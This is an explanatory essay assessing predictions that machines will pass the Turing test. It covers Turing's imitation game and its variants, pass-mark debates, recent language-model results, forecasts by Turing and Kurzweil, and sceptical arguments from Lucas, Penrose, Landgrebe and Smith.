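# Is the prediction that machines will pass the Turing test well founded?

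## The Turing test and the different predictions made about it

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 under the name "imitation game". A judge exchanges written messages with partners he or she cannot see or hear, and then says who is human. Since then, some people have been sure that machines would one day pass, and others that no machine ever could. In the last few years, several research groups have reported passes. These reports are hard to compare with the predictions because the name "Turing test" covers many different tests, and because "machines will pass" can mean several things.

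### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game played by a man, a woman and a judge. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typewritten answers which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy, since the man can also claim to be the woman. He then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to deserve discussion.

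The players communicate by typing, so a machine isn't disadvantaged by having no face or voice. The questions can cover almost any subject. As examples, Turing gives requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move. In his imagined answers, the player declines to write the sonnet, takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. A machine has to match human weaknesses as well as abilities, and Turing expected a well-programmed one to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

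The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the empirical question of whether computers can play the game well enough to pass, or soon will, from the conceptual question of whether passing would show that they have some level of thought. On the reading in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing held that doing well in the game was enough for thinking, but that a thinking machine might still do badly. This report considers only the empirical question, since one can reject this view entirely and still expect machines to pass.

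### One partner or two

Experimenters run the test in two forms. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a machine and a person, called the human witness, and decides which is human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Turing's 1950 game was a three-party test. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he proposed a two-party version in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player.

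Suppose a judge in a three-party test asks both partners what they had for breakfast. One replies, "toast but i burnt it so mostly coffee". The other replies, "Porridge with blueberries. I try to eat well before a long day." The judge thinks a computer would not mention burnt toast or leave out capital letters, and so picks the first partner as the human. If that partner was a large language model (a program that can converse because it was trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations) and had been told to type carelessly, the machine has won the game. In a two-party test, the judge would have seen only one of the replies and could not have compared the two.

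Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons why the three-party form is probably harder for the machine. The judge can compare it with a real person rather than an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two partners is human. In a two-party test, a judge who calls everybody human passes every machine. Turing worried that jurors might instead say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. The share of two-party judges who take the machine for a human therefore means little without knowing how often the same judges recognise real people.

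### What Turing left open

Turing set no length for the game. The five minutes that many experimenters allow appear in his paper only in a forecast of how well computers would do in about fifty years. Jones and Bergen take the figure as his suggestion for the test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, reply that he never specified a duration, and Turing's wording supports them. The length of a game is also only a rough measure of how much questioning takes place. When Jones and Bergen let games run for 15 minutes, the typical conversation with each partner had 22 messages. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish without a time limit. Their games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average.

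Turing also said little about the judges. His 1950 forecast mentions an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he added that the jurors should not be experts on machines. Temtsin and colleagues followed this condition and excluded computer scientists and philosophers from their human-against-machine games. Others want the most demanding judges they can find. The forecasting site Metaculus has had a question open since 2022 titled *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, where "adversarial" means that the participants try hard to unmask the machine.

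The human witness matters as much as the judge, since in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the witness. A bored student who types three words at a time is easy to beat. Turing's paper first casts a woman as the witness and some pages later a man, and scholars still argue over whether the machine should imitate a woman, a man or people in general. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), the question has no hidden answer, because Turing kept varying the design and described the goal of the imitation only loosely. Segersven and Henttonen treat the choice of witness as part of what the test measures. On their account, a machine passes when its fluency exceeds the judges' ability to tell members of their own group from outsiders. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could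 not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Another question is what the judges know and what the players may do. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, went back to the script of the 1952 broadcast. Turing let the judge ask anything and allowed the computer "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". He did not discuss whether judges should practise beforehand, learn the machines' usual weaknesses or earn money for a right answer.

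The design of a Turing test can decide whether a model passes. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports two tests of the same off-the-shelf model. In the simple test, the judge chatted for two minutes with a single partner, who was always a machine. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with a machine and a human witness side by side, and both humans earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. The model passed the simple test and failed the enhanced one. Because the time, format and pay all changed together, the experiment cannot show which change made the model fail, but it does show that a claim that a model passes the Turing test is incomplete unless it specifies how the test was run.

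### Thirty per cent or fifty

The largest gap in Turing's account is that it sets no pass mark. He predicted that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification. In a three-party test, every wrong verdict is a win for the machine, so his prediction amounts to the judge picking the machine as the human in at least 30% of games (the machine's win rate). Many people have since treated 30% as the pass mark, including the organisers of a 2014 event who announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Temtsin and colleagues object that Turing was predicting how far computers would have come by a certain time, not defining success.

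Most recent experimenters use 50% instead of Turing's 30%. At that win rate the judges do no better than chance, which is what "indistinguishable" ought to mean. A machine can meet Turing's threshold and still miss the later one. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the language model GPT-4.5 did this, winning 36% of the time when it had no persona prompt (instructions to play a particular human character). ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which is uncomfortably close to 30% for such a simple program.

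The 50% bar seems to be about as strict as the standard Turing set. He asked whether judges would go wrong as often with the machine as they do with the man and the woman. Temtsin and colleagues played the man-and-woman game to find out how often that is, and the judges were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. If those games are typical, the men fooled judges about half the time, and a machine would have to do the same to meet Turing's standard.

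The coin-toss bar has its own weakness. A machine meets it when an experiment fails to show that judges beat chance, and a small experiment will often fail to show this even when they do. With 37 games, the 95% confidence interval around the 43% figure ran from 28% to 59%, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the players apart. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA. Their judges distinguished ELIZA from people at a rate well above chance, so they cannot all have been guessing.

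The table lists some of the versions of the test that matter most for the predictions. Its last row comes from a public bet made in 2002 between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who disagrees. The forecasting page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the bet's interview rules.

| Test | Time | Partners | Judges |
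|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, main studies | up to 5 minutes | one machine, one human witness | undergraduates and paid online participants |
| Jones and Bergen, longer study | 15 minutes | one machine, one human witness | paid online participants |
| Temtsin and colleagues | no limit; 14 minutes on average | one machine, one human witness | members of a university, without computer scientists or philosophers |
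| Segersven and Henttonen | no limit; 30 to 100 minutes | one machine, one human witness | volunteers from a Finnish university's database |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours for each interview | one machine, three human witnesses | three chosen judges |

As of late 2026, language models have passed the five-minute, fifteen-minute and Finnish tests, but there is no record of any machine passing a two-hour test with chosen, forewarned judges. An older model, GPT-4-Turbo, failed Temtsin and colleagues' test.

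### Four claims in one sentence

"Machines will pass the Turing test" can mean that a pass is possible in principle, that it will happen some day, that it will happen by a given date, or that it will happen under a given set of rules. People switch between these claims without noticing, although different evidence is relevant to each.

Turing's official thesis was that a machine could in principle pass the test. He asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well" and explicitly set aside how the computers of 1950 would perform. Only a general argument could refute this thesis, such as a proof that ordinary conversation requires something no program can do, and no number of failed machines would be enough. A single pass would prove the thesis, at least for the kind of test that the machine passed.

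The prediction that a machine will some day pass the Turing test is stronger than the claim that one could, since many possible things never happen. Money could run out, or judges could learn to spot machines as fast as engineers improve them. A single pass would prove the prediction right, but no length of waiting can refute it, because a pass could always come later. Waiting can make it less probable, though. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to a first pass within fifty years, 25% to a first pass after that, and 50% to no machine ever passing. If fifty years go by without a pass, only the last two possibilities remain, and the second of them is twice as likely as the first, so she should now put the probability of a pass at one in three. The opposite prediction, that no machine will ever pass, can be refuted by a single pass but never proved by waiting.

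A prediction with a date can be clearly proved wrong only if everyone agrees beforehand on what would count as success. Turing's own predictions used different standards. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years computers would win 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In 1952 he said that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts do not conflict, because the first sets a far easier target. Proudfoot concludes that the popular story, in which Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000, is a myth.

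Fixing the rules removes that ambiguity, since a pass on a laxer test can then no longer confirm the claim, nor can a failure on a stricter one refute it. If the claim also names a machine, one good experiment can refute it. Judges in the experiment by Temtsin and colleagues identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, which refutes the claim that this model, with the prompt it had, could pass under those rules. The result is only weak evidence about later models. A claim with rules but no date or named machine again can't be refuted by waiting, so a forecast that others can properly check needs both rules and a date. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet comes close, but *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), the statement of its terms on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, gives only high-level rules and leaves the detailed procedures to a committee.

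### How to judge a forecaster's confidence

Someone can make a checkable forecast and still be far too sure of it. One way to judge this is to compare the forecast with a base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened, used as a starting estimate before looking at the particulars of the case. Suppose a builder promises to finish a new kitchen by Christmas, and the owner learns that three of the last ten kitchens on her street were ready on the promised day. The base rate is then 30%, and the ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. If she instead used this builder's own last ten jobs, and he had finished eight of them on time, her starting estimate would be 80%. She has no formula for deciding which reference class her kitchen belongs to.

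Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one turns out to be right. If a builder says he is 90% certain of each of many finishing dates, he is well calibrated when about nine in ten of those jobs finish on time. The result of a single job does not show whether he was overconfident, since even well-calibrated 90% forecasts fail about one time in ten. Similarly, the outcome of one confident prediction about the Turing test does not show whether the confidence was justified. Judging that requires looking at the reasons behind the prediction and at how similar forecasts have fared.

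## Why a pass was expected

The people who expected machines to pass had good arguments that a pass was possible, but they based their predicted dates on much rougher estimates. Turing admitted this in the paper that gave the first date.

### Turing's sum

Turing's 1950 forecast included a date, a score and the storage capacity the computer would need, about 10^9. He measured storage in binary digits, so that is about 125 megabytes, or some forty photographs from a phone. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 digits, roughly 6,000 times fewer.

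Turing guessed the figure of 10^9 binary digits from estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15. He favoured the low end, and thought that people probably use most of their store to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for higher kinds of thinking. He would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play the imitation game well, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. Speed did not worry him, because the parts of existing machines comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster.

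That left the program. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily at this rate for fifty years might finish the job. Without a single day off they would write

1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits,

which is just enough to fill the store. With 250 working days a year the total falls to 7.5 × 10^8, a small difference in so rough an estimate.

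Turing had already named fifty years before he did this sum, which only works out how many people the job would need in that time. By the same arithmetic, 600 people would finish in five years and six people would need five centuries. He also assumed that nothing would go "into the waste-paper basket", which means that his sixty workers would know from the start what to write. He could conclude only that a medium-sized office could do that amount of writing.

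Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be short. The experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He had taught one child-machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

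Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his forecast, and offered "recitations tending to produce belief" instead. One of them compares the mind to an onion. Each mental operation explained in mechanical terms is a skin to strip off in the search for the real mind, and perhaps the last skin has nothing inside it. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for the forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. He published the forecast because he thought conjectures suggest useful lines of research, provided that nobody confuses them with proved facts. His paper gives no reason to treat the forecast as more than a conjecture.

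### From fifty years to a hundred

Turing made a bolder forecast in his 1951 radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* than he had in 1950. He thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was replying. The 1950 forecast allowed judges to be right 70% of the time, and a judge who does that well is not finding the task extremely difficult. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was "plenty of room for others".

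Turing made his remark about "at least 100 years" about eight months later, in a BBC discussion of the test, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He was answering Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician, who had said he would like to be there for the match and perhaps make up some of the questions, but supposed it was a long time off.

Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited both broadcasts for publication, thinks the second forecast concerns a more substantial kind of success. He takes Turing to mean that judges would be wrong about a machine as often as they are about a man pretending to be a woman in 2052 at the earliest. That is more precise than anything Turing said on air, since Newman asked only when a machine would stand a chance, not when it would pass, and Turing gave only a minimum time.

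The 1951 forecast is hard to reconcile with the one from 1952. Turing compared the questioning he had in mind to a viva voce, an oral examination. The example in his 1950 paper is already fairly searching, with an examiner pressing a candidate on why "a winter's day" would not do in a sonnet. Perhaps he thought a clever mathematician who prepared his own questions would be a far worse opponent than an ordinary examiner, or perhaps he had become more cautious. Either way, Turing is the person most often quoted for the confident view, and he put the date at least half a century later when he imagined a determined judge.

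### If a brain can do it

Turing had a much better argument that a pass was possible at all. In the 1951 talk, he started from a property of digital computers that he called universality. A computer can replace any other calculating machine, because a programmer can instruct it to work out what that machine would do and print the same answers. If the brain is also a sort of machine, a suitable program will make a computer behave like a brain, which includes producing typed conversation. If the program copied a particular woman's brain closely enough and she served as the human witness, the judge could only guess, and the machine would win about half its games.

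The imitation does not have to be perfect, since the judge sees only the words. Turing still listed several assumptions that a critic "can quite reasonably" challenge. One is that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, though the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. Another is that the computer has enough storage and speed. Turing thought it would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine.

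Even if all of this holds, somebody still has to find the program. Turing compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who sets out to write a book about family life on Mars with too little paper and no idea what to write. The emulation argument implies that the program could exist, but it doesn't show how to write it.

In the 1952 discussion, Turing used the brain to answer the objection that machines would be too slow. Newman had pointed out that a program to play perfect chess on the Manchester machine would take only an hour or two to write but thousands of millions of years to run. He thought it very unlikely that engineers would ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. He said one might think it hopeless to try with a machine if brains did not already do these things in a reasonable time. A brain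 is a physical object of modest size that holds a conversation in real time, so there is at least one efficient way to do it.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who also took part, was less impressed. The brain has about 10^10 cells and the machine had half a million digits, so matching the count would take some 20,000 such machines. Even then, he expected "too much logic" in the result. Turing replied that size was what mattered, and that if any machine could do the job, the existing computer could do it with a larger store.

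The best-known modern version of this argument is from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would amount to human-level artificial intelligence. He concluded that such intelligence will arrive in that time, "absent defeaters", meaning things that would stop people from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

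The argument needs the clause about defeaters to get from "a machine could pass" to "a machine will pass". Anyone who accepts that the brain is a physical system that a computer can simulate should be very confident that a pass is possible in principle. To expect a pass some day, they must also think that research will continue long enough and that nobody will stop it, which is likely but less certain. The argument gives no reason to expect a pass in 2000 rather than 2100 or 2300. It also covers only brain emulation, and a machine that worked differently might still pass if emulation turned out to be hopelessly difficult.

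### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described another way to pass, at least in principle, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He wanted to show that behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence, so he described a machine that would obviously pass and obviously not think. Suppose a test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and a list could contain every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a first message, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one and sends the second message from it. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three messages, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only looks things up, but each of its replies is one that a sensible person could have given.

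The list would be enormous. Take a very short test of eight messages, each 300 characters long, written with 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks). The conversation has 2,400 characters, and each can be any of the 30 symbols, so the number of possible strings is

30^2,400 ≈ 10^3,545.

Nearly all of these are gibberish. In ordinary English, the earlier letters make the next one fairly easy to guess, so each character carries little information. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses a cautious estimate of about one bit per character, which reduces the number of strings that look like English to about 2^2,400, or 10^722. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80.

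In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but denies that it is physically possible. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a test such a machine could survive. He assumes ordinary speech of 200 words a minute, with five bits of information a word. This comes to about 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He then gives the machine an absurdly large memory, a sphere nearly seven billion light years in radius that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^-35 metres. This memory would hold roughly 5 × 10^183 bits, enough for only 37 seconds, or some 120 words, of conversation.

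In a universe with ten times the radius, the machine would last only about 0.6 seconds longer. Shieber's other corrections shorten the time. A reply stored at the far edge of the sphere would take billions of years to reach the judge, so he requires signals to arrive before the test ends, which lowers the limit to 27 seconds. Some work in quantum gravity ties the amount of information a region can hold to its surface area instead of its volume, which lowers the limit to 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion digits in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

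Someone or something must also write the table's replies. No person could answer 10^722 conversations, although Shieber, following Block, imagines the replies as those a certain Aunt Bertha would have given. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) sets a ground rule that sentient beings must not create the table by acting out responses to all possible inputs. Without people to write the replies, the builder would need a program that could already hold the conversations, and that program could take the test itself.

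Block and Shieber were arguing about whether a pass would prove intelligence, but their arguments also bear on whether machines will pass. Block's table shows that a mechanical procedure could in principle produce a sensible conversation of fixed length, but it gives no reason to expect that anybody will build a machine that does so. Shieber's limit applies only to machines that store whole conversations in advance, so it does not rule out a pass by a machine that makes up its replies as it goes along. In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot suggests that Turing and Newman had dealt with lookup machines in 1952, when they mentioned searches lasting thousands of millions of years. Newman's example was chess, but the difficulty is much the same for conversation.

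In the same paper, Block gave a much more practical reason to expect a pass: people are easy to fool. His evidence was ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist with only about 200 lines of code. ELIZA looks for key words and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so someone who types that her father is afraid of everybody may get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" If a message has no key word, ELIZA can return to something she typed earlier, such as a remark about her boyfriend. Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

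Block concluded that a more complex program, still without any intelligence, "may be able to fool most any human judge". He meant this as an objection to the test and didn't say when it would happen. But it is one of the better reasons for expecting a pass, because it requires neither a theory of the brain nor an enormous machine. ELIZA's 23% win rate in Jones and Bergen's recent games gives his conclusion some support. Block added, however, that the program rarely fooled anyone for long if the person set out to explore what it could do. His argument therefore supports a pass with trusting judges and short conversations much better than a pass with suspicious judges who have two hours.

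### Kurzweil's trend line

Unlike the arguments from principle, Ray Kurzweil's case for 2029, which he published alongside the 2002 bet, tries to give a reason for a date. Computing power per dollar had grown exponentially for a century, through several changes of technology, and he expected this to continue. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. Brain scanners were also improving exponentially, so engineers would be able to observe the brain in ever finer detail, work out how each region does its job and reproduce those methods on computers that were by then fast enough to run them.

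Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He assumed that it has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs about 200 calculations a second, which gives a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. Errors in the estimate did not worry him much, because exponential growth makes up for them quickly. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, an estimate that is 1,000 times too low delays the date by only ten years.

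The software part is weaker because there is no measure of how well we understand the brain that one could extend like the trend in the price of computing, and sharper images do not improve that understanding at a known rate. Biologists have had a complete map of the connections between the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, and they still cannot fully predict what the worm will do. Kurzweil was also counting on scanners that did not exist, including robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity from inside.

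In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil still expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. He credited cheap computing with making large artificial neural networks practical.

Machines passed short tests before his deadline, but not by the method he predicted. Designers trained large language models to predict the next piece of a passage, using more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The networks inside these models are loosely inspired by ideas about nerve cells, but nobody made them by scanning a brain and copying its language regions, and the capillary robots still do not exist.

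The hardware forecast was more accurate, although it overestimated how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10^13 operations a second at ordinary precision. That is about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, or about 1/400 of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. At his pace of one doubling a year, the card is almost nine years behind schedule. The gap is smaller if one counts the less precise arithmetic that language models use, and "calculation" was never an exact unit. Kurzweil was right that growth would be exponential. Newman, who in 1952 doubted that computers would ever become more than one or two thousand times faster, was wrong by a factor of many millions.

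How much credit Kurzweil earns depends on whether one is grading the date or the argument. Suppose that in 2002 a forecaster gives a 60% chance that engineers will have copied the brain's methods by 2029, and is sure that a machine will then pass. If they fail to copy them, she gives a 10% chance that a machine will pass in some other way. Her overall forecast is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, or 64%.

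Suppose a machine now passes and nobody has copied the brain. Her 64% looks good, but she had given only a 4% chance to what happened. Someone who relied on her reasoning would have invested in brain scanners and ignored the people training programs on text. These numbers are invented, and Kurzweil may well have thought other routes more likely than she did. Still, most of his published case for the software was about the brain.

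A defender could answer that Kurzweil identified the cause that mattered, cheap computing, and guessed wrongly only about which method would benefit. Cheap computing helps almost every approach to artificial intelligence, because researchers can try more methods and are likelier to find one that works. This seems right, and training a large language model does take a vast amount of computing. But the argument that some method will work, unlike the argument that engineers will copy the brain, gives no particular reason to expect success by 2029 rather than 2019 or 2049. His success with short tests is therefore a reason to take his next forecast about the price of computing seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust his next forecast about brains. It also settles little about the bet itself, which requires a far harder test.

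Turing predicted the method more accurately. He expected a machine to learn most of what it needed, and thought that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", a description that fits the engineers who train language models today. In 1952 he hoped for a "sort of snowball effect", in which a machine that had learned some things would turn out to have picked up others that nobody had taught it. His storage figure was probably far too small. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, contains 175 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up 2.8 × 10^12 digits, almost 3,000 times what Turing allowed, although nobody knows how small a program that passes could be.

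## Why a pass was thought impossible or remote

Some sceptics argued that certain things lie beyond any computation, however fast. Others argued that a machine without a human life could not talk convincingly about one. Few doubted that computers would become fast and cheap. Most were attacking a broader idea than Turing's game, usually that the mind is a machine or that computers will match human intelligence in general, so it takes some work to determine what their arguments imply about the game itself.

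### A truth the machine cannot prove

The best-known mathematical argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind.

1. A machine has a finite number of basic operations and built-in assumptions. Someone could write them all down as a formal system, which is a set of starting statements with fixed rules for deriving others. Whatever the machine puts forward as true is then a theorem of that system.
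2. Suppose the system can do simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never yields both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a formula, G, that amounts to the statement "G cannot be proved in this system".
3. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G.
4. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.
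5. The machine cannot produce G as a truth, but a person who follows the argument can see that it is one. So there is something a mind can do and the machine cannot.

An engineer could add G to the machine's assumptions, but the result would be a new machine with an unprovable formula of its own. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first name a definite machine, and Lucas then finds a formula that it cannot prove.

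Turing had already answered an argument of this kind, which he called the mathematical objection. *The Mathematical Objection*, by Copeland, quotes Turing's 1948 answer that the theorem causes trouble only if "one is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". In 1950 Turing added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. In his view, people's contradictions are slips that they correct when they notice them, and a machine that made and corrected slips in the same way would still have its own G.

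The weak point is the fifth step. A person can be sure of G only if she is sure that the machine is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. She can prove that G is true if the machine is consistent, but a suitable machine can prove that too. Lucas thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency without a formal proof, since thought would otherwise be impossible. That may be reasonable, but the difference between mind and machine then depends on an informal assumption rather than a theorem.

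Even if Lucas was right on every point, his argument would not help a judge much. To write down G, she would need a complete description of the machine, and for a program the size of GPT-3 the formula would be far too long to type. If she sent several pages of symbols, an ordinary human witness would say they didn't understand, and the machine could say the same. The machine has to imitate a fallible person, and most people cannot follow Gödel's proof.

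Lucas accepted that engineers could build a machine "to simulate any desired piece of mind-like behaviour". He denied only that one machine could simulate every piece, and an hour of typed conversation is one piece. He also accepted that a very complicated device might have a mind of its own, though he would then no longer have called it a machine. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument and still consistently expect a machine to pass the Turing test next year.

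### Penrose and the long interrogation

The mathematician Roger Penrose drew a stronger conclusion in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. In his summary of the book, Penrose (1990) argued that conscious thought, including mathematical insight, does not consist of following a procedure, so the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He suggested looking for this process in the poorly understood region between quantum and classical physics, though he admitted that most physicists saw no need for a new theory there. If he is right, Turing's emulation argument fails, because it assumes that a computer can calculate what a brain will do.

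Unlike Lucas, Penrose made a forecast about the test. He guessed that no computer of the kind we now use would properly pass it, "at least not in the foreseeable future". He left "properly" vague but said it would require extensive to-and-fro probing, and he mentioned Turing's five minutes and 30% as a much weaker standard. In *Shadows of the Mind*, his 1994 sequel, he wrote that a long enough interrogation ought to reveal a robot's lack of consciousness. The book's reviewer in the *London Review of Books* took Penrose's theory to mean that computers will never pass.

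The philosopher Tim Maudlin thought this could not follow from Gödel's theorem. In *Between The Motion And The Act* (1995), he points out that Penrose can understand and answer only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, so a computer could in principle store his answer to each. Such a store of answers would be Block's table. This is a fair reply to an argument from pure mathematics, since the table is ruled out by its size and not by Gödel's theorem.

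Maudlin also imagines a super-mathematician who checks every whole number, to infinity, to find out whether each is the sum of four squares. No computer can do that, but a computer can still give her answer, "yes", because there is an ordinary proof. In the same way, a brain might rely on physics that no computer can simulate and still produce conversation that a computer can imitate. Penrose needs the further claim that whatever computers lack shows up in typed conversation. His evidence comes from what mathematicians can see to be true, and people seldom display that sort of insight in casual conversation with a stranger.

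In one passage Penrose seems to give up the claim. Maudlin quotes him as denying that his arguments show it is impossible to simulate the output of human thought, since a computer might get everything right by chance. The forecast is also hard to refute, because Penrose never said how long the questioning must last to expose a machine. If a machine got through two hours, he could reply that a third hour would have exposed it.

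In *The ascendancy of man*, an interview in Times Higher Education, Penrose said that a future science might make it possible to build a genuinely intelligent device, but "it certainly is not going to be via computing".

### Conversation and the weather

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept that a computer could calculate what a brain will do if somebody supplied the right equations and starting conditions. They claim, without relying on unknown physics, that nobody can ever obtain these. A computer runs a mathematical model, so it cannot hold a conversation without an adequate model of conversation.

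Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, describe three obstacles they consider insurmountable in training a machine to "engage convincingly in human conversation". First, dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, partly because a reply can depend on much more than the message before it. Second, conversation varies as much as human culture does, so no set of training examples could be large enough. Third, people leave a great deal unsaid. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window, but the words alone don't show this.

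In their latest version of the argument, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rely on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth per round is

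(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%.

A single player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, so her growth per round is

√0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

Someone who knew only the average across players would be badly wrong about the future of almost every one of them. Landgrebe and Smith think human behaviour is also non-ergodic, but much harder to handle because nobody knows its rules. They argue that future conversations will differ in kind from those a machine learned from, so doing well on the old ones doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new ones.

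This is a serious problem for predicting what people will do, but less serious for imitating them. Nobody can predict how Peters's gamble will go for one player, but anyone with a coin can write out a run of wins and losses that looks exactly like a real one. Likewise, a machine in the imitation game doesn't have to predict what a particular woman would have said, only say something a person might have said. The coin example shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to imitate. It doesn't prove that a program can fake conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble is too simple to generalise from.

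Their reply to the emulation argument has the same gap. They object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events, and so could not forecast an open environment, but the test requires only one person's side of one conversation. Their practical objection is much stronger. Setting up the simulation would require measuring the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with everything around them that affects the brain.

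Landgrebe and Smith's claim may not cover short conversations. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. Forecasts are good for tomorrow and poor for next month, so by this comparison a machine might well manage ten minutes of chat. In their 2019 paper, they also grant that machines may master dialogue in "highly restricted contexts", and they set aside Turing's 1950 test as a criterion of general intelligence. They ask instead for a machine that can discuss an open-ended range of topics without the person having to make allowances for it.

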